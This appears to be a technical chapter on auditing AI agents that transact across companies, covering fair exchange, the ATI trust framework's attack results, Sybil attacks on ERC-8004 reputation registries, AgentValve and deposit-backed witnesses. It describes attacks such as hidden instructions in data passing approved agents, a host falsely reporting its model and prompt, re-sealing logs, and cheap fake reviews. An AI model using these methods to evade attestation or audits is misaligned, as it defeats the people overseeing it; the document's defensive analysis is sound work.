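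The hosting firm can avoid most of the undecided cases by having its harness resend a message and withhold payment until an acknowledgement arrives. If the firm pays without one, the auditor may still not know what happened to the message, but can say that the firm didn't confirm the supplier had received it before paying.

### The last acknowledgement

Once the supplier has signed an acknowledgement, it doesn't know whether the firm received it. The supplier could ask the firm to confirm receipt, but then the firm wouldn't know whether its reply arrived.

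Adding messages does not help, because any exchange of fixed length has a last message that gives one side proof it still needs. The side sending that message already has all its own proof and can stop before sending it. For example, the supplier might wait for the firm's signed order and then refuse to sign for it, leaving the firm bound to an order it cannot prove the supplier accepted.

This is an instance of the fair-exchange problem, which requires that either both parties receive what they are owed or neither does. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that the problem has no solution when parties may behave maliciously, unless everyone trusts an identified participant in advance. Their proof already assumes that the network delivers messages within a known time, so a faster or more reliable connection would not remove the problem.

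A trusted third party can make an exchange fair by collecting both items and then forwarding each to the other side, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe. "Optimistic" protocols avoid using an intermediary for every message by calling on the third party only when something goes wrong. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that if such a protocol is fair and lets both sides finish in reasonable time, a party that holds off calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. A supplier with this advantage might, for instance, keep an order open for a few minutes while it looks for a better-paying customer.

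*Two Party Fair Exchange* (Dalton, Thomas and Cheung, 2023) challenges the impossibility result, arguing that strong fairness does not require a third party. This claim and the earlier proof can both be correct only if they rest on different assumptions or different definitions of fairness.

A shared log could act as the third party for the purchasing agent. The contract could treat a message as delivered once the log has accepted it, and require both agents to check the log every minute. An inclusion proof would then prove delivery even if the supplier refused to sign anything. The log would have to hold the whole message, encrypted, because the supplier cannot recover an instruction from its hash. Both companies would also depend on the log to stay online and show them every message.

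### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine several of these checks and measure how many attacks they stop. ATI has five parts, which they call planes:

- Identity checks that the agent holds the private key behind its identifier.
- Trust checks that a participating organisation has certified the agent, and that the certificate is still valid. Each organisation certifies only its own agents, so there is no central authority.
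- Attestation compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions.
- Policy checks every database call for forbidden writes, repeated transactions and bulk exports.
- Accountability records the permitted calls in a signed hash chain.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with five agents each, although the attacks involved only two of the organisations. They tried 14 attacks, each with five wordings and five models, and ran every combination three times. Five language models judged the outcomes. The first four planes can block a request, and together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. For three attacks, they inferred some of the intermediate results. Without those three, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

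The averages conceal large differences:

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four blocking planes |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's record | 20% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
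| Data contain hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

ATI works well when a fixed rule can identify the attack. It does little against hidden instructions, which arrive through an approved agent with a valid certificate. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

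The results provide less evidence about long chains, because all eight organisations ran within one program that verified a request's key and certificate only where it entered the network, and attested only the first agent it reached. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the simulation does not repeat the checks for later agents. When a request passed between organisations, the only entry check was whether the receiving organisation had revoked its partner, although the policy rules still applied to every database call. In the buyer's case, the freight company could therefore replace its agent's model without detection. Nguyen and Husain recommend that a real deployment send the signature and certificate with every step and attest each receiving agent.

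The design would also need changes before the purchasing agent could use it. ATI's policy does not let a request from one organisation change another's records, so the supplier's agent could not enter the buyer's order. In the released software, the calling agent's own host reports which model and prompt are running, so a dishonest hosting firm could report the approved ones while running others. ATI's log also has no outside witness, so the firm could shorten or re-seal it.

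### How failures add up along a chain

Even if every agent gets its own check, a long chain is less reliable than any of its links. Suppose a request passes through five links, and each has an independent 95% chance of leaving sound evidence of identity, authority, attestation and what happened. The chance that all five do so is

`0.95^5 ≈ 0.77`

If each of five links in a chain independently recorded complete evidence for 95% of requests, nearly one request in four would have a gap in its evidence. With ten links, the chance of complete evidence would fall to about 60%. To reach 95% over five links, each link would have to be about 99% reliable.

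The links may not be independent, since several companies might use the same cloud provider or chip maker. The result for five links could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how often the links fail together. A shared provider can therefore improve this figure, but a single fault at that provider may then destroy the evidence for the whole chain.

Keeping a second copy of each record helps if the main risk is that records go missing. If each link has two independent copies, each with a 95% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives at every link is about 99%. Second copies help less against false records, because the auditor has to decide which of two conflicting copies to believe. The buyer can also shorten the chain by having the supplier's agent return freight quotes and the purchasing agent make the booking. The buyer would then no longer depend on the supplier's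 agent to pass on the freight limit correctly.

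## Who the witnesses and reviewers are, and what they gain

Outside witnesses and reviewers can expose a false log only if they are independent of the hosting firm. If a log has seven witnesses and five must sign each head, the firm needs three dishonest witnesses to show the buyer and a regulator different histories. If anyone may become a witness, the firm can register three under invented names more easily than it can bribe three.

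In a Sybil attack, one party registers many false identities to gain influence over a network. John Douceur showed in a 2002 paper that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities can rule this out only under unrealistic assumptions. Picking witnesses at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 independent volunteers register as witnesses, the hosting firm adds 100 invented ones, and the log draws seven names at random from the 200. The chance that at least three belong to the firm is about 78%.

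### Open, invited and deposit-backed membership

With open membership, anyone can join at little or no cost. The buyer has to assume that honest members outnumber fake ones, or that creating fake members costs more than an attack using them would earn.

With invited membership, the buyer has to assume that whoever chooses the members is honest and knows which of them share an owner. Invited membership suits the purchasing agent because the buyer, the bank and the supplier could each name two witnesses and agree on the seventh, so none of them would control three. But strangers' agents can't deal with each other this way until someone draws up a list of members that they all accept.

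A deposit makes each identity expensive. If every witness has to lock up 1,000 euros, a firm that creates three fake witnesses ties up 3,000 euros, which it loses if it breaks the rules. The buyer has to assume that somebody can prove the breach and that the deposits exceed what the firm could gain. If the disputed payment is 4,800 euros, deposits of 3,000 euros may be too small.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, so that agents from different companies can find and assess each other without an agreed intermediary. Membership is open. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published a draft in August 2025, and the first contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The standard has three registries:

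- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores clients' scores, with labels for what each score measures.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100.

The validation registry is the most relevant to an audit. For example, a validator could re-run the purchasing agent's decision to pay 4,800 euros and publish the result. The draft by De Rossi and colleagues lets the validator be one trusted agent, a committee or a service backed by deposits. As of May 2026, this registry had no confirmed deployment on a main network. When the official project added a blockchain called 0G in June, 0G Labs (2026) announced only the identity and reputation registries.

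The other two registries have provided a large test of open membership. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a layer 2 network, from the launch on each until 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
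| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract calls the listed services live, but the count includes any service declared in a valid file, so the share of working agents may be lower. Many registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a file. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Bulk registration isn't always suspicious, since some platforms register identities and pass them on to users. One account on Base transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

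The abstract also gives slightly different figures for the agents left without reviews: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. Either way, removing the flagged reviews leaves most rated agents on two of the three blockchains with no reputation.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent currency to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account.

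This rule can flag innocent people. If 50 strangers buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange's account may be the first funder of all 50. Xiong and colleagues excluded contracts as funders, but they don't say they excluded exchanges' ordinary accounts, and they give no false-alarm rate. The rule can also miss coordinated reviewers, because an attacker could fund each account from a different source or through a contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts gave no further scores.

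The reviewers' behaviour supports the overall finding better than the exact percentages. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of that blockchain's total. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. Independent customers are very unlikely to have produced that pattern.

Ethereum's reviews may be more informative, because flagged reviewers wrote fewer than half of them. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have higher adjusted reputation scores, though this doesn't establish that their activity led to the higher scores.

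### What a false reputation costs

At the median fee, 1,000 false reviews would cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base, plus the cost of setting up the accounts. Often one review is enough. The registry's summary is a plain average, and the deployed contracts accept values far outside any normal scale. If an agent has `n` reviews with an average of `m`, one more review changes the average to any target `t` if its value is

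`v = (n + 1)t - nm`

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about -155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Using the median score instead would stop this trick, but an attacker could still outweigh 1,552 honest reviews by posting slightly more false ones, which would cost about $4.20 on Base. Most agents there would not be worth attacking at that cost. Xiong and colleagues found that the median total received was $0.70 among agents on Base whose payments they could trace. But $4.20 would be a trivial expense for a supplier hoping to win a 4,800-euro order.

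Requiring evidence of a real transaction would help only if someone checked it. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task. On Base, reviews that declared a payment came from flagged reviewers as often as those without evidence, because the registry doesn't verify the declaration. A signed receipt from a bank would be harder to fake, although an agent's owner could still pay the agent from another account and review it.

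Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they don't quote. Their main point already appears in an earlier version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, which required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer but acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible. That version describes the protocol's contribution as making reviews public in one format, and its proposers expect others to build systems that rate the reviewers. The deployed contracts no longer require authorisation and bar only an agent's owner and operators from reviewing it. Anyone requesting an average rating has to name the reviewers to include.

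This is a reasonable defence of a data format, but it leaves the buyer to decide which reviewers are genuine. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the expected systems for rating reviewers have yet to emerge. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) reports tests of Cairn, a recent attempt to pool agents' experience, against simulated liars and colluding groups. Cairn gives old ratings less weight and treats scores based on few ratings with caution. That caution alone would not stop 1,000 fake reviewers, because their ratings would look like plenty of evidence.

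### AgentValve: limiting what fake identities can gain

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Their system limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with fake ones, without trying to identify which ones are fake.

Each agent can trust another up to a set amount of money. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts the freight company's agent up to 500 euros, and the freight company's agent trusts a new supplier up to 300. The purchasing agent may then pay the new supplier up to 300 euros. The money goes directly to the supplier, while a contract reserves 300 euros of trust on both links so that no other payment can use it.

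The purchasing agent then reports how the purchase went. A positive report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 300 euros from the purchasing agent to the supplier. A neutral report releases the trust without adding a link. A negative report permanently removes the 300 euros from both links. If the agent doesn't report before a deadline, the contract treats this as a neutral report.

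Let `H` be the honest agents and `A` all the identities that an attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any time

`F_H ≤ C(H, A)`

`F_H` is the total that honest agents could lose on unresolved payments and on any further payments the contract would then allow. `C(H, A)` is the total trust on links that lead directly from honest agents to the attacker's identities. Every route from an honest payer to the attacker must cross one of these links, and the contract never lets two payments reserve the same trust. If honest agents extend 600 euros of trust to the attacker, they can have at most 600 euros at risk. That limit stays the same even if the attacker creates 10,000 more identities that trust each other for millions.

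Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to a network derived from Ethereum transactions and to artificial networks. The amount at risk stayed at the limit. It grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler policies, which relied on the number or the value of positive reviews. The proof already guarantees the first result, and the simpler policies had no limit, so the test mainly shows that the software follows the design.

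This protection also causes the system to refuse some honest agents' payments. In the Ethereum-derived network, which had 1,055 agents, the system admitted only 13% of 100 sampled payments when it allowed one route of at most two links. It admitted 50% with up to eight routes of ten links each. Another 44% would have been refused under any route limits, because there was too little trust between the parties. In denser artificial networks, the system admitted nearly all payments under generous limits.

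New suppliers also have to pay to enter. They can buy their first trust from a "TrustRoot", a founding member that the design assumes to be honest, for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive. A supplier would need to pay 4,800 euros to accept a 4,800-euro order immediately, or it could pay 100 euros, make small sales and build up trust from satisfied customers. The fee means that splitting one business into 100 identities brings no extra trust, but it also favours established suppliers. The arrangement still depends on whoever chose the TrustRoots, so membership is ultimately by invitation.

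The guarantee limits losses at any one moment, but not over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the trust becomes available again and the attacker can repeat it. Ten undetected rounds at the 600-euro limit would cost honest agents 6,000 euros. A malicious buyer can also file false negative reports to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage in proportion to what the attacker has paid honest agents. With routes of up to ten links, each euro paid could destroy at most nine euros of trust.

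AgentValve covers payments, not the selection of witnesses for a log. The same idea could apply to witnesses, since an earlier system, SumUp, used a trust network to limit the influence of fake voters. A log might similarly limit how many signatures it counts from witnesses who depend on the same few endorsements.

### What a deposit can punish

A deposit works best when the misconduct leaves proof that a program can check. Suppose a witness signs two heads for the hosting firm's log, both for 1,000 entries but with different hashes. Anyone who has both can submit them to the contract that holds the deposit. The contract checks the signatures and takes the money, without having to determine which history is true.

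If the heads cover different numbers of entries, different hashes prove nothing, because the log may have grown. The accuser then needs inclusion proofs showing two different versions of the same entry under the two heads. Someone who steals a witness's key can produce the same evidence, so an honest witness that protects its key badly may also lose its deposit.

An omission leaves no such proof. If the harness never logged the supplier's cheaper offer, an honest witness would sign the incomplete log's head, and that signature would not conflict with anything else it had signed. Someone would have to show a judge that the offer existed, perhaps with the supplier's receipt, and that the witness had a duty to notice.

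A signed promise can make some omissions provable. If the log's operator signs a promise to add a submitted entry within an hour, and a head issued after that hour covers a log without the entry, the promise and the full log together prove the breach. This works only for entries that someone submitted. The penalty also falls on the operator, so it doesn't give witnesses a reason to look for missing actions.

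The deposit also has to be large enough. If a split history would save the hosting firm 4,800 euros and it needs three witnesses, deposits of `D` deter it only if

`3 × p × D > 4,800`

where `p` is the chance that someone brings the conflicting heads together. If `p` is 50%, each deposit has to exceed 3,200 euros. If the same witnesses serve 100 buyers with similar payments, the firm could cheat all of them at once, and each deposit would have to exceed 320,000 euros. Comparing heads more often is cheaper than demanding deposits that large.

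Deposits can also support reviewers who re-run work. Developers in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum describe AgentChain, in which the party that performs a computation locks a deposit and others have at least 24 hours to challenge the result. The two sides narrow their dispute to a single step, as with a dispute committee, and the loser forfeits its deposit. In AgentBond, from the same discussion, two out of three reviewers decide whether an agent delivered what the client requested, so the choice of reviewers matters here too. AgentBond was on a test network, as was the link between AgentChain and ERC-8004, so no real money was at risk.

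Another contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion argues that a deposit without a way to verify work or settle disputes gives too little security for most applications. The argument is right for omissions, where the fault is hard to prove.

### Who pays, and who might collude

Storing log heads takes little space, but a witness also has to stay online, protect its key and keep its records for years. If the hosting firm pays for this and can replace the witness at any time, the witness has a reason to avoid reporting problems. If the buyer pays, the firm may distrust the result. A fixed fee from both sides, under a contract that neither can end alone, gives the witness less reason to favour either.

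A witness paid per signature can save work by signing every head without checking that it extends the last one, and nobody will notice as long as the log is honest. The buyer could test for this by occasionally sending false heads from a dummy log that looks like a customer's, since a witness that did the check would not sign them.

Firms that run their own logs could instead witness each other's logs at no charge. This costs little, but a group of hosting firms may share an interest in suppressing customers' complaints. Two firms could also agree to overlook each other's faults. Each log therefore needs some witnesses from outside the industry.

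A reward for reporting conflicting signatures makes bribery riskier. Suppose the hosting firm bribes three witnesses, each with a deposit of 3,200 euros, and the contract pays half of all forfeited deposits to whoever reports them. Any of the witnesses could report all three, lose 3,200 euros and collect 4,800. But if the firm secretly owned the witnesses, it could report them itself once the buyer became suspicious and recover half of its deposits. A larger reward would let it recover more, so the rest of the money should go to the victim or be destroyed. The reward doesn't deter witnesses from agreeing to ignore an omission, because that leaves no conflicting signatures to report.

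### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Honest reviewers with separate owners can still make the same mistakes, as network members can when they all rely on one assessor. If seven reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the hosting firm, the majority wrongly clears it about 0.3% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when all seven use the same language model and share its mistakes.

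Most groups will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a shared flaw misleads every reviewer in 5% of cases, and that independent mistakes in the other cases bring each reviewer's total error rate to 10%. Three reviewers would then reach a wrong majority about 5.8% of the time, and seven about 5.0%. Adding more reviewers can't bring the rate below 5%, because the shared flaw affects them all.

Reviewers who share an employer may also lack independence. Seven accountants at one firm may follow the same checklist, rely on the same summary of the evidence and want to keep the same client. Counting their views as seven independent opinions is much like counting seven accounts with one owner as seven witnesses.

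Before relying on a panel, the buyer can measure how often its reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 logs, each with one planted fault, and each reviewer misses 50 faults. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about 25 misses in common. If they have 45 in common, the second reviewer adds little, and the buyer would do better to replace one with a reviewer who uses a different model or checks different records, such as the bank's.
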